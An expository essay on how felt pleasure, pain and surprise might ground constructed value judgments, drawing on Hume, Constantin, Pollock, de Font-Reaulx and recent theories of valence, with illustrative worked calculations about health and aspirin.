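# Felt values and constructed value judgments: how pleasure, pain and surprise ground preferences

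## What is the difference between a value that is felt and one that is worked out?

People value things in at least two ways. Some things, such as a headache, seem good or bad just from experiencing them. Others seem good or bad only to someone who has a concept of them or a belief about their effects. One old and attractive view is that people build all values of the second kind out of what they feel. Philosophers have debated this view for centuries, and experimenters have more recently joined the debate.

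A person with a headache dislikes the pain as she feels it, and she would dislike it even if she had no word for it and no idea what caused it. Holding an aspirin doesn't feel like relief, but she wants the tablet because she expects the pain to fade after she swallows it. If she lost that expectation, the tablet would be worth nothing to her, though her head would hurt as much as before.

The badness of the headache is a *felt value*, meaning goodness or badness that seems present in an experience itself. Her verdict on the aspirin is a *constructed value judgment*, an evaluation reached by generalising, combining or predicting. The first definition includes "seems" because philosophers disagree about whether the badness belongs to the pain or comes from the sufferer's attitude to it.

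Sarah Constantin, who publishes as srconstantin, wrote in 2015 that people perceive value directly in some situations and must construct every other value judgment "out of simpler concepts, via means such as inference, generalization, or composition". Her obvious examples of directly perceived value are pleasure and pain, and she adds a less obvious one, "surprisingness". A year earlier, her *Dopamine, Perception, and Values* (srconstantin, 2014) argued that a fast pre-conscious process picks out the surprising along with the pleasurable and the painful.

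Constantin's two main examples, preferring to be healthy and valuing aspirin, need different amounts of construction. A sick person feels bad directly, but her preference for being healthy covers flu, migraine, food poisoning and many conditions she has never had, as well as this evening's nausea. She has to group these states as "sick" or "healthy" before she can have the preference. Valuing aspirin also requires a model of what the tablets do to headaches. Constantin describes all this as evaluations spreading through a network of concepts.

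Felt and constructed evaluations can also conflict at the same moment. Constantin gives the example of a swimmer who feels unpleasantly cold in the pool but is glad to be exercising. Her gladness doesn't stop the cold from feeling unpleasant, so her overall view of the situation has to include both evaluations.

Constantin claims that people construct value judgments from simpler *concepts*, and she supports this with examples rather than experiments. She does not say that the ingredients are always feelings, and she explicitly leaves open whether pleasure and pain make up all the rest. A much older argument makes a stronger claim.

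### Hume's chain of questions

David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry* (1751), imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, because sickness is painful. Hume thinks the man can never give a reason for hating pain. The man might also say that he needs health to work, that he works for money, and that money is "the instrument of pleasure". Hume considers it absurd to ask for a further reason.

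The passage is the last of five considerations that Hume brings against the idea that reason is the sole source of morals. It looks like a proof that reasons must stop at a feeling. It looks that way because Hume takes two steps in quick succession:

1. One thing cannot be desirable for the sake of another without end, so something must be desirable "on its own account".
2. Whatever is desirable on its own account is so because it agrees immediately with human sentiment.

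The threat of an endless series supports only step 1, that the chain has a last link, and leaves open what that link is. Philosophers call the value of the last link *intrinsic value*, the value a thing has for its own sake, as opposed to *instrumental value*, which it has because of what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) contains nearly the same series of questions, about moderate eating and regular exercise, but there the person may reply that being healthy is a good way to be. Someone who gives that answer stops at health, one link before Hume's man did, and doesn't mention pain.

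Some philosophers doubt step 1 as well. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, thought that an end in one context is a means in another, so there could be no timeless list of ends. Hume's longer route gives him some support, since the man who needs health to earn money may also need money to pay a doctor. Monroe Beardsley went further and denied that instrumental value presupposes anything with intrinsic value. Even if something had intrinsic value, he argued, we could not know it, so it could play no part in our reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this as overreaching, because something might have intrinsic value even if we could not know it. That seems right, but Hume's argument requires that something actually does.

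Hume's separate argument for step 2 is the better part of his case. We can learn through reason that a course of action tends towards a certain end, but if we were indifferent to the end, we would be just as indifferent to the means. For example, someone could know everything about what exercise does for the heart and still not care. Hume therefore holds that we use reason to work out how to attain happiness or avoid misery, while "taste", which gives pleasure or pain, supplies the impulse to act.

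Hume uses "sentiment" to mean much more than bodily sensation. Right after the exercise passage, he says that virtue is also an end, desirable for the immediate satisfaction it conveys, and that some "internal taste or feeling" must distinguish moral good from evil. This feeling comes only after we understand the facts. In a case of ingratitude, an onlooker feels blame only once she knows all the circumstances, including that one person showed good will and did favours, and that the other returned indifference or harm.

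A felt value may need concepts to trigger it, which the headache and aspirin examples don't show. The onlooker's blame is a feeling, but nobody could have it without the idea of a favour. The value still counts as felt because the evaluation itself comes as a feeling, not as the conclusion of an inference.

### Why felt value is not the same as intrinsic value

In the headache and aspirin example and in Hume's chain, the felt values are intrinsic and the constructed judgments are instrumental, but this pairing may not hold in every case.

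Recent work comes close to it too. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, quotes Hume's chain to illustrate how some values depend on others. His own example is Miriam, who values a flu vaccination because she expects it to lower her chance of catching flu. He writes the value of any outcome *o* as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of the outcome. Each Impact term is how much *o* changes the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ, according to the person's own beliefs. The vaccination is worth a lot to Miriam if she is very vulnerable to flu, but its impact, and therefore its value, is close to zero if she is already immune.

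The formula separates intrinsic from instrumental value cleanly. It does not separate felt from constructed. In the body of the paper de Font-Reaulx describes the basic ingredient of value as a capacity to evaluate *experiences* as positive or negative; in the formula the basic ingredient is intrinsic value. The two coincide only if experiences are the only things people value for their own sake. (He does not think that the basic evaluation comes down to pleasure and pain, a suggestion he calls empirically implausible.)

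Health is the obvious counterexample. William Frankena, an American moral philosopher, included "health and strength" in his list of intrinsic goods, along with pleasure, knowledge, friendship and the just distribution of benefits. In Plato's *Republic*, as translated in *What Are the Wages of Justice?* (Anderson 2019), Glaucon says that we welcome harmless pleasures for their own sake, put up with medical treatment and athletic training only for what comes of them, and prize health for both reasons. Most scholars read this division as the modern contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value. Anderson argues instead that "what comes of" a good means the rewards it earns when others recognise it, so some of its other effects can count towards its value "because of itself". On either reading, people prize health partly for itself, but they need the concept of health to do so.

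The pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation is a clearer example. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested that it may be good for its own sake. It need not feel any different in the hand from other pens of its day. Its special value depends on knowing what Lincoln did with it, so the value judgment is entirely constructed. Yet on Kagan's suggestion, nobody has to value the pen as a means to anything else.

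Some would object to calling this value intrinsic. Christine Korsgaard pointed out that philosophers had conflated two distinctions: whether a thing is valuable as an end or as a means, and whether its value comes from its own internal properties or from its relations with other things. Lincoln's pen would then be valuable as an end because of its history, which is a relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts the point but keeps the traditional word, using "intrinsic" to mean "for its own sake". This section does the same for convenience.

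The same pain can have a negative felt value and a positive instrumental value. When a cook touches a hot pan, the pain is bad while it lasts, but it makes her pull her hand away before the burn gets worse. She feels that the pain is bad, but she or her doctor has to work out that it is useful.

Constructed judgments tend to differ from felt ones in that they depend on beliefs. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines wanting to give his sister penicillin for her pneumonia. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would go from valuing it highly to valuing it little. His point is about instrumental values, but it also applies to Lincoln's pen, which loses its special value once its owner learns that it is a fake. Beliefs can dull pain too, as placebos show, but people don't get rid of a headache by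 finding a mistake in their reasoning.

Introspection is of limited help in telling the two apart. Yudkowsky observes that "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" do not feel like different types of belief, even when a person holds the first only because of the second.

### Two meanings of "higher-order preference"

Constantin calls values "higher" when people construct them about more abstract concepts. A *higher-order preference* in this sense is a preference about something general, such as health, built from simpler evaluations.

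In a 1971 article, Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have certain desires. A smoker who wishes that she did not crave cigarettes has a second-order desire. Her wish to be healthy is abstract and takes a lot of working out, but it is not second-order in Frankfurt's sense because it is not about her desires. Frankfurt thought that only humans seem able to form second-order desires. Preferences about general things may not be limited to humans, since an animal that avoids a whole class of foods may already have a simple one.

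### Three things "grounding" can mean

Hume's chain suggests that feeling grounds value. This claim can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The origin claim is that people acquired their values through episodes of feeling. For example, someone cares about health because illness once hurt them. Constantin's account is closest to this claim, since it concerns how people construct value judgments. In her 2015 statement, she does not argue that the pains of illness make health worth wanting.

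The motivational claim is that values move people to act only through feeling. Hume believed something like it, since he wrote that reason on its own "is no motive to action". Its broadest form is psychological hedonism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* defines as the thesis that only pleasure and pain move us.

Two versions of this claim are easy to confuse. Feeling might be what pushes people to act, or it might be what they are trying to get. Yudkowsky describes a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. A feeling may have pushed her to act, but she was trying to save her son's life, and she would not be there to enjoy the result. A philosopher who insists that she acted for the sake of a feeling, the importance she attached to her decision, is treating what may have pushed her as what she was trying to get.

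The **justification** claim is that feeling makes values worth having. Ethical hedonism, the sweeping version, holds that only pleasure has value and only pain or displeasure has disvalue. Jeremy Bentham asserted both this and psychological hedonism in the first two sentences of his best-known book, which may be one reason readers still confuse them. A distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) helps to separate them. A *motivating* reason is one for which somebody acts, and a *normative* reason is one that favours the action. When Hume asks the man why he exercises, he is asking for a motivating reason. When he concludes that something must be "desirable", the word can mean either that people can desire the thing or that they ought to.

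A feeling can start a preference, motivate it now or give a good reason for it, and ordinary cases show that these roles can occur separately. A diner who spends a night vomiting after a plate of oysters may avoid them for decades. Feeling explains how the aversion began, and disgust may still motivate it, but one bad plate is a poor reason to think that oysters in general are bad. The pain that lung disease would bring may give a smoker an excellent reason to stop, even if he feels nothing about it today. Someone can also back away from a cliff edge in fear without ever having fallen.

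The claims also need different evidence. An experimenter can test the claim about origin by checking whether people who never had the relevant feeling lack the value. She can test the claim about motivation by checking whether people whose feelings have been blunted by illness or a drug still pursue what they say they care about. The claim about justification cannot be tested in the same way. A scientist who traced every human value back to some pleasure or pain would still need an argument that those feelings make the values worth keeping.

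## How is a preference for health or aspirin built from felt pleasure and pain?

If people acquire their values through episodes of feeling, they still need a way to get from a few miserable days to a lasting wish to be healthy, and then to a preference for aspirin. They could do this by generalising over what they have felt, combining concepts into new ones, and predicting what will lead to what. These are roughly the means that Constantin lists, except that she includes the broader "inference" where this section uses prediction. All the scores and probabilities in this section are illustrative, not measurements.

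### Generalising from bad days to ill health

A woman remembers six days. She had flu on one, food poisoning on another and a hangover on a third, and they felt like −6, −8 and −4. On the other three she was well, and they felt like +2, +1 and +3. She doesn't yet have a preference for health, because she only remembers how each day felt. Once she sorts the days into "ill" and "well", she can compare the averages. The ill days average −6 and the well days +2, so being well rather than ill is worth 8 to her.

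Her preference depends on how she sorts the days as well as on how they felt. If she blames the hangover on the party and counts that day among the days when she was well, the averages become −7 for ill days and +0.5 for well days, and her preference for health shrinks to 7.5. If she sorts the same six days by the colour of her socks, she might find that days in blue socks average −1 and days in grey socks −3. That gives her a preference of 2 for blue socks, but sock colour doesn't help her predict how she will feel tomorrow.

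"Ill" may be a better category than "grey socks" because it collects things that lie close together and far from everything else. Constantin considers this test of a good category in *What's a good ontology?* (srconstantin, 2015). She points out that closeness depends on how one measures it, and that the best measure is subjective until people agree on a goal. More broadly, she thinks the best concepts are those most useful for the agent's goals. That looks circular, because one of the goals is to be healthy, and nobody can have that goal without the concept. Felt values offer a way around this, because someone with no concept of illness still has a reason to notice what tends to come with feeling dreadful, such as fever, vomiting and weakness.

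"Ill" can't just mean "feeling bad", though, or the preference for health would be a preference for feeling good under another name. People also count raised blood pressure as ill health, even though they usually can't feel it. Suppose the woman learns that she had it on a seventh day, which felt like 0. Her ill days now average −4.5 and her preference for health falls to 6.5, even though she now has another reason to look after herself. Raised blood pressure is bad mainly because it may lead to a stroke, and an average of her past feelings doesn't include that future risk. So generalising explains only part of an adult's preference for health, and prediction has to explain the rest.

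Constantin met a practical version of the sorting problem when she tried to build a network for automated medical diagnosis, as she describes in the first post of her series (srconstantin, 2015). Researchers would read journal articles reporting that A raises the risk of B by some amount, then enter A and B as linked nodes. But one study might link a risk factor to having a heart attack before 50, and another might link a different factor to the number of heart attacks over a lifetime. Using two nodes for these outcomes would require a figure for how early heart attacks relate to repeated ones, which she doubted she could find in any paper, but with a single node she could not compare the two risk factors. Somebody had to decide what "heart attack" covered, even though it is about as clear as medical concepts get.

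John Pollock, an American philosopher who worked on designs for artificial reasoners, argues in *Evaluative Cognition* that people have to use general values despite these difficulties. He supposes (unrealistically, as he admits) that 300 yes-or-no facts are enough to describe a situation. That already allows 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. No brain could store a ranking of them all, but a brain could store a value for each simple feature that matters and add up the values of those present. For 150 such features, he estimates that this would take around 300 entries.

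Pollock also argues that most of these entries can't be innate. To value democracy, an agent needs the concept of democracy, which it could hardly have without knowing a good deal about the world. He thinks even "mother" and "father" are probably not much simpler. He therefore starts from states like hunger, thirst, fatigue and pain, which affect how much people like their situation without depending on any belief, and he relies on conditioning to attach value to beliefs later. He calls conditioning a crude mechanism and settles on it largely because he can't see an alternative. His argument is about how an agent could feasibly work, so it is weaker evidence about how children actually come to care about things.

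### Combining concepts

In composition, a person combines concepts into a new one, such as "unicorn" from "horse" and "horn", and can then evaluate it. For example, someone who dislikes headaches and long flights can dread a headache on a long flight.

How bad should she expect it to be? Pollock's default is to add. If P and Q are two features of a situation, she may assume that

V(P and Q) = V(P) + V(Q)

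until she has reason to think otherwise. His own exception is a playful friend who offers her a dish of vanilla ice cream on condition that she eats a dill pickle first. Say that the ice cream is worth +5 and the pickle −1. Addition predicts +4, but she may find that the two in sequence come to only +1. In that case she should store the combination as an entry of its own. Pollock defines what a feature contributes in a context as the value of the combination minus the value of the context. After the pickle, then, the ice cream contributes 1 − (−1) = 2, where normally it would contribute 5.

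Storing exceptions works well as long as they are rare, but Constantin gives an example where they would not be. A lion is majestic on the far side of a fence and terrifying on the near side. Adding a value for "lion" to a value for "fence" could not produce both reactions, and having a separate concept for each side of the fence would be very inefficient. She suggests that people instead value survival and predict which arrangement is more likely to kill them.

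### Predicting what an aspirin will do

Wanting an aspirin also depends on a prediction. De Font-Reaulx's formula, V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ), can put a number on it if *o* is taking the aspirin and r(o) is what that is worth in itself. In an appendix he defines its Impact on another outcome *x* as

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

P(x | o) is how probable the person thinks *x* is if *o* occurs, and ¬ means "not". The first bracket is the value she should expect, as far as *x* is concerned, if she takes the aspirin. The second is the value she should expect if she doesn't. Since the probabilities of *x* and not-*x* add up to 1, the expression simplifies to

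Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(¬x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | ¬o)]

In other words, Impact is how much *x* matters, multiplied by how much *o* changes its probability.

Let *x* be a headache that lasts all evening, worth −10, and let its absence be worth 0. The woman thinks the headache will last with probability 0.3 if she takes the aspirin and 0.8 if she doesn't. The Impact is −10 × (0.3 − 0.8) = +5. The tablet tastes bitter, so r(o) is −0.5, and taking it is worth 4.5. On a day when she has no headache and no prospect of one, both probabilities are 0, so the Impact is 0 and the aspirin is worth −0.5 because of its taste. It is also worth −0.5 when she has a headache but believes the tablets are chalk, since she would then expect the headache to be equally likely to last whether or not she took one.

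The −10 is itself a sort of prediction. Pollock treats a feeling as a rate at which value accumulates over time, so the headache's −10 might stand for five hours at −2 an hour. To value the aspirin properly, the woman has to estimate how much the headache would hurt and how long it would last.

De Font-Reaulx contrasts his formula with value iteration, a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from scores. Value iteration calculates the total value to expect from a situation. With the aspirin, the woman's evening still comes to −3.5, but without it the evening would come to −8. His formula isolates the aspirin's contribution, which is the difference of 4.5.

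The probabilities need similar care, because people mostly take aspirin when their heads hurt. Suppose that a headache spoils the woman's evening on 30% of the days when she takes aspirin and on 2% of the days when she doesn't. If she put those frequencies into the formula, the Impact would be −10 × (0.3 − 0.02) = −2.8, as if aspirin caused headaches. De Font-Reaulx avoids this by replacing *o* with do(o), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The woman imagines intervening to make *o* happen while leaving her beliefs about the causes of *o* unchanged, so that reaching for the tablet no longer counts as evidence of a headache. He also recommends replacing the conditional probability with the probability that *x* would happen if *o* did, since two events can occur together without one causing the other.

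The remaining term, r(o), seems closest to raw feeling. In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that innate reward signals, such as those triggered by food or bodily harm, are *evidence* about a quantity he calls basic value, much as the pattern of light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. On this view, the −6 for flu is a reading, and averaging over several ill days gives a steadier estimate. Reasoning can also change the estimate directly. In his example, someone wants a donut, reads "600 calories" and wants it less. He argues for the proposal mainly from problems with rival accounts of reward, so it is a hypothesis about how minds work, not an experimental result. If it is right, people construct values from feelings but can also overrule those feelings.

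### Counting each effect once

In longer causal chains, the same effect can be counted twice. Suppose that a lasting headache feels like −6 and also raises the probability of a sleepless night, which is worth −8, from 0.4 to 0.9. The headache's Impact on the night is −8 × (0.9 − 0.4) = −4, and adding the −6 gives the −10 used in the earlier calculation. The aspirin's 4.5 therefore already includes the benefit to her sleep.

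If she also lists the sleepless night as a separate outcome of taking the aspirin, she counts the better night twice, because she has already counted it as part of the headache. The aspirin lowers the probability of a sleepless night from 0.80 to 0.55, so the Impact is −8 × (0.55 − 0.80) = +2. Adding this raises the aspirin's value to 6.5, which is 2 points too high.

De Font-Reaulx's appendix has no explicit rule against this. It describes the *x*'s as outcomes on which *o* "causally bears", and that phrase covers remote effects as well as immediate ones. Pearl's notation doesn't help either, because it only blocks changes to beliefs about the causes of *o*, and the double counting occurs among its effects. The formula does give the right answer on either of two readings:

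1. The sum covers immediate effects only, and V(x) carries everything that follows from each of them. This gives −0.5 + 5 = 4.5. (If aspirin also acted on sleep directly, the sum would need a term for that direct part alone.)
2. The sum covers all effects, near and remote, but uses each one's intrinsic value r(x) in place of V(x). This gives −0.5 + 3 + 2 = 4.5.

The value of *not* having a headache can cause the same error on the first reading. V(x) already measures the headache against its absence, so V(¬x) should be zero. If the woman also calculates V(¬x) with the formula, she gets +4 for the sleep that a clear head protects. The gap between the two values then widens to 14, and the aspirin again comes out at 6.5. This doesn't undermine the idea behind the formula, but programming it exactly as written could give the wrong number.

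Pollock, by contrast, corrects for double counting in his rule for combining stored values. Suppose being ill is worth −6, being ill and alone −8, and being ill on holiday −9. For a woman who is ill and alone on holiday, adding the last two values gives −17, which counts the illness twice, so Pollock subtracts the shared part: −8 − 9 + 6 = −11. He has a separate rule for when one stored description contains another, in which the value of the more detailed description replaces that of the less detailed one.

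### Constantin's network of concepts

Constantin's model centres on concepts like "headache", which the formula takes for granted. She pictures a person's concepts as nodes in something like an artificial neural network. Some nodes generalise over the nodes below them, as "animals" does over dogs, snakes and fish, and others combine them, as "unicorn" does. Each node also carries a probability distribution over how much the person likes things of that kind, so it can represent anything from a firm liking to a vague guess.

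Evidence about value then spreads up and down the network. If someone enjoys playing with a cat, her estimate for cats rises, which raises her estimate for animals and then for dogs. How far the liking should spread depends on how alike she expects animals to be. Suppose she starts out neutral and finds that cats are worth +6. If she is as unsure about animals in general as she is about how much one kind differs from another, the standard statistical rule for normal distributions attributes half of the +6 to animals in general, so her estimates for "animals" and "dogs" both become +3. If the variance between kinds is three times the variance for animals in general, the estimate for animals rises by only a quarter of the +6, to +1.5. Constantin doesn't commit to numbers like these, but they show how liking one thing can be strong or weak evidence for liking another.

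To evaluate a whole situation, a person starts from the nodes that it activates and infers which others should be active too. Constantin writes the result as f(N) · V. Here V is the list of values on all the nodes, and f(N) is how active each node is once the inferences are done. The dot means that the person multiplies each node's activity by its value and adds up the products. For the swimmer in the cold pool, the sum might look like this:

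| Node | Activity | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Exercise | 1 | +5 | +5 |
| Missing a hike | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Getting rained on | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | +0.6 |

On balance she is mildly glad to be there. Constantin actually thinks value has several dimensions, which may include pleasure, beauty, health and love. A person would get a total for each dimension, and could combine the totals into one number only if she had decided how much each dimension matters.

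Constantin calls her thoughts "very speculative" and says she drew them mostly from introspection. The biggest gap in her model is prediction, which she puts inside f and leaves unexplained because she doesn't know how to describe it in terms of neural networks. As a result, the model explains how a liking for cats could become a liking for dogs better than it explains how a dislike of headaches leads someone to take aspirin.

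### What comes from Ayn Rand

Constantin calls the computation of f "teleological measurement". The term comes from Ayn Rand, the novelist who founded Objectivism and set out her theory of concepts in *Introduction to Objectivist Epistemology* (1966–67). In the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Teleological Measurement* entry, Rand says that all measurement needs a standard that serves as a unit. In evaluation the standard is an end, and a person grades actions by how far they achieve or frustrate it. For example, someone with a limited income weighs each purchase against everything else the money could buy and against their other goals. Outside material matters, Rand thinks the limited resource is time.

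Constantin keeps the term and the idea that people judge a choice against a whole structure of values. She says the quantitative interpretations are her own, and one of them, the weighted sum, conflicts with Rand's text. Rand holds that teleological measurement uses only ordinal numbers (first, second, third), but a weighted sum needs cardinal numbers, which measure amounts. If a woman ranks health first, friendship second and money third, we can't tell from her ranking whether friendship and money together would outweigh health. Rand grades means by how well they serve an end, which is closer to the aspirin calculation than to f(N) · V, although the aspirin calculation also needs amounts.

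Pollock gives a reason to side with Constantin. Without amounts, nobody could work out the value of a combination from the values of its parts, and every combination would need its own place in the ranking. Pollock argues that people don't need to read numbers off their feelings to compare amounts. They can see that one line is twice as long as another without a ruler, and they can likewise tell whether they like one thing a lot better than another or just a little better. A ranking alone could not capture that difference. This seems right, although a sense of "a lot better" may be too rough for adding up many values.

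### Is soup for a sick friend good three times over?

Constantin points out that her weighted sum counts some goodness more than once, which she considers desirable. Bringing soup to a sick friend is good, it is a kind of generosity, which is also good, and generosity is a virtue, which is good too. All three nodes are active, so their values are added. With +2 for the soup, +3 for generosity and +4 for virtue, the act scores 9.

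A problem arises when someone learns a new category. Suppose the woman could go to a concert worth 10 instead, and she chooses the concert. Then she learns the category "kindness to the ill", places it between soup-bringing and generosity, and gives it +3. The soup now scores 12, so she stays with her friend. That may be the better choice, but nothing about the friend or the soup has changed, and she has learned nothing new about either. The same method would make a small snub worse every time someone found another name for what was wrong with it.

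In *Extension & Universality* (srconstantin, 2015), Constantin writes that if an agent's old concepts work well, a new one should add to its knowledge without invalidating what it already knew. This case seems to fall short of that standard, because a new concept has overturned a choice without giving any reason to think the choice was wrong.

Constantin justifies counting this way by arguing that people think better of things that are good "in high generality". A prudent action remains a good idea over time, and a just action remains a good idea no matter who does it to whom. She sees much of ethics as a search for this kind of invariance, which she thinks people find by moving to higher levels of the network. She also compares her sum with a method for measuring similarity, in which two items count as more alike if they share categories at several levels. The comparison is only partly helpful,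 because an extra category above the soup doesn't add a benefit for anybody in the way that a shared category can add a similarity between two things.

The point about invariance is good, but it doesn't support triple counting. A woman can learn something important about the visit by thinking through whether it would still be a good idea next month, or with the roles reversed. The number of categories she has between "soup" and "virtue" depends on her vocabulary, and is a poor measure of how often the visit would still be a good idea across such cases.

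Constantin leaves f open, so the weights might shrink as the categories multiply. If every active node gets an equal share, the soup scores the average of 2, 3 and 4, which is 3, and adding "kindness to the ill" at +3 leaves it there. Averaging stops the score from rising automatically with each new category, but the score still depends on vocabulary, because adding a category worth +7 instead would raise it to 4. Averaging also removes the triple counting that Constantin wanted to keep.

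A better alternative is to treat a category as evidence about the act's value. If the woman hears only that a neighbour did something generous, she might guess that it was worth +3, the average for generous acts. Then she learns that the neighbour brought soup, that the friend was hungry and that the visit cheered her up, and she revises her estimate to +5. She shouldn't add the original 3, because it was an earlier estimate of the same value. If the visit had woken the friend from her first sleep in two days, the right figure might be −1, even though the act was generous.

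Categories already work like this in the other half of Constantin's model. A person's liking for cats raises her estimate of the value of animals, which she can use when she meets a dog. But when she strokes a cat worth +6, she doesn't add another 3 because the cat is also an animal. Pollock's rule that the more detailed description takes precedence also supports this.

De Font-Reaulx's formula can also avoid the extra counting, but only if we read "causally" strictly. He defines an outcome as a set of possible worlds, so "somebody performs a virtuous act" counts as an outcome, and it would be true if the woman brought soup. But while bringing soup causes the friend's hunger to ease, it is an example of a virtuous act rather than a cause of one, so a sum of its effects shouldn't include its virtue.

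Generosity can sometimes count in its own right, and the evidence view would go too far if it ruled this out. Hume thought people value virtue for the immediate satisfaction it gives. Someone who values generosity for its own sake can reasonably count both the friend's comfort and the generosity of bringing the soup. These are separate, because soup from a paid delivery service might have comforted the friend just as much. But she can't count virtue as a third value, because here being virtuous just consists in being generous.

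## What do pleasure and pain tell us about value?

A woman can score a day of flu at −6 and a headache at −10 without knowing whether the numbers measure how bad the experiences were, how much harm her body registered, or how strong an urge she had to make them stop. Philosophers and psychologists use the word *valence* for the pleasant or unpleasant side of a mental state, and they disagree about what valence is. The answer matters to anyone who thinks that people build the value of health and aspirin out of felt pleasure and pain, because those values would then depend on valence.

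### Pain that doesn't bother people

Pain seems to have at least two parts, though it ordinarily feels like a single thing. People with pain asymbolia, a clinically well-documented condition, can recognise that they are in pain, but the pain doesn't trouble them. Fabrice Teroni's *Valence, Bodily (Dis)Pleasures and Emotions* reports that when pricked with a needle, they usually smile and say something like "That's painful, but I don't care". According to Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023), morphine, oxycodone, prefrontal lobotomies and some brain lesions can have a similar effect.

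Teroni thinks that these patients have a feeling that represents part of the body as damaged but is otherwise neutral. He compares them to someone who has had such a wonderful day that damage to their car doesn't upset them. The patients' smiles and words don't prove this, because a person might also smile at an unpleasant feeling if they had stopped caring about unpleasantness. But the simpler explanation is that they still have the sensation but it no longer hurts.

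One stroke patient seems to show the reverse, unpleasantness without a sensation of pain. The stroke had damaged sensory areas in the right half of his brain, and he had no pain sensations in his left hand or arm. When Ploner, Freund and Schnitzler (1999) stimulated the hand with a laser, he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, and he wanted to avoid it. He rejected every description on a list that included "warm", "burning", "slight pain" and "intense pain". Two philosophers had cited him as a case of unpleasantness that wasn't about anything, but Peter Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, points out that their quotation left out where he felt it.

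He is only one patient, but together with pain asymbolia, his case suggests that the badness of a headache is distinct from the throbbing. The competing accounts of valence are attempts to explain that badness.

### Valence as badness itself

On the *hedonic account*, valence simply is value. The unpleasantness of a headache doesn't stand for anything bad, because it is the bad thing. Olivier Massin, in *Bad by Nature*, defends a close relative of this view, although he takes pains to be events in the body and not in the mind. He argues from how pain feels:

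1. Experiences of pain normally present pains as they are.
2. They present painfulness, the property that makes a pain a pain.
3. They present pains as bad.
4. They don't present the badness as something separate from the painfulness.

Massin concludes that painfulness and badness are the same property. This would explain what the pain of a nearly frozen foot and the pain of a sunburnt back have in common. They share no obvious sensation, but both are bad for the person who has them.

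The fourth step gives less support than it seems to, because failing to notice two parts in an experience is poor evidence that it has only one. For example, most people don't notice separate sensory and unpleasant parts in their pains, but asymbolia suggests that both are there.

### Valence as a rough sense of good and bad

Carruthers thinks that valence represents goodness or badness. In a 2018 paper that Gordon Worley quotes in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, he compares it to a rough sense of number. An animal can see that there are about thirty dots on a screen without having the concept of thirty. It can tell thirty dots from forty, though not from thirty-five. Similarly, a creature can sense that one thing is worse than another without having any concept of badness. This would help explain how people can like one thing a lot better than another without reading numbers off their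 feelings, as Pollock thought they could.

According to Carruthers, valence represents *adaptive value*, roughly how far something helps or harms survival and reproduction. Natural selection fixed the value of a few things, such as drinking when thirsty and damage to the body, and people learn the rest. For example, the value they have stored for apples goes up or down a little when an apple is more or less pleasant than they expected. Valence also draws attention and guides choices, since people imagine their options and usually take the one that feels best. Carruthers argues that valence can do all this only because it carries information about adaptive value. On the leading theories of mental representation, that is enough for valence to represent it.

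A representation of badness can be wrong, unlike badness itself. Someone who enjoys a calorie-free drink gets the pleasure that normally comes with nourishment without being nourished. On the hedonic account, her pleasure is as good as any other, but Carruthers's account implies that it is something like a mistake about the drink's value.

Carruthers also distinguishes two ways of finding something bad. A trainee doctor and an expert can both see that a patient's injury is bad, but only the trainee finds the sight unpleasant. Critics presented this as a counterexample, because both doctors represent the injury as bad. Carruthers replies that the expert applies the *concept* of badness, whereas valence needs no concept. Having got used to blood, the expert still makes the constructed value judgment but no longer has the felt value that once accompanied that judgment.

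### Valence as an order

*Imperativists* think that an unpleasant experience is more like an order, such as "Close the door!", than a statement, such as "The door is closed", which, unlike an order, can be true or false. They disagree about what the order concerns, as Manolo Martínez and Luca Barlassina explain in *The informational profile of valence*. Martínez thinks that the unpleasantness of a backache amounts to "less of this damage". Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward think it amounts to "less of me", where "me" is the experience itself.

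Barlassina argues in *Valence* that unpleasantness is an order to lessen the sensation. When a hot pepper burns your mouth, you run for milk even though you know the pepper hasn't damaged your mouth. If the unpleasantness were a claim about damage, knowing that the claim was false should stop you, whereas an order to lessen the sensation would still apply.

Carruthers could answer that perceptions often survive correction. A stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. But that person doesn't try to straighten the stick, whereas the pepper eater does drink the milk. Carruthers can give a better answer using his idea that people can evaluate their own feelings as well as the things that cause them. The pepper eater may be treating the burning sensation as bad in its own right. That explains why they drink the milk, but it means that experiences, as well as things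 like wounds and approaching bears, can seem bad.

Carruthers mainly objects that we don't need orders such as "more of this experience" to explain learning and choice. If valence already represents how good an apple is, we can explain both by saying that people store, compare and correct values.

He also thinks that imperativists predict the wrong brain areas. An order to do something should involve regions that plan movements or keep goals in mind, such as premotor and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Neuroscientists instead find valence mainly in networks that link the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, with deeper regions such as the ventral striatum and the amygdala. Martínez and Barlassina reply that the command "less of this" specifies what to do but not how, so it needn't involve motor planning. It isn't an intention either, since an exhausted marathon runner can feel an order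 to stop and still intend to finish. Their reply greatly weakens the objection from brain evidence, but it also makes imperativism harder to test, because the theory no longer predicts any particular location.

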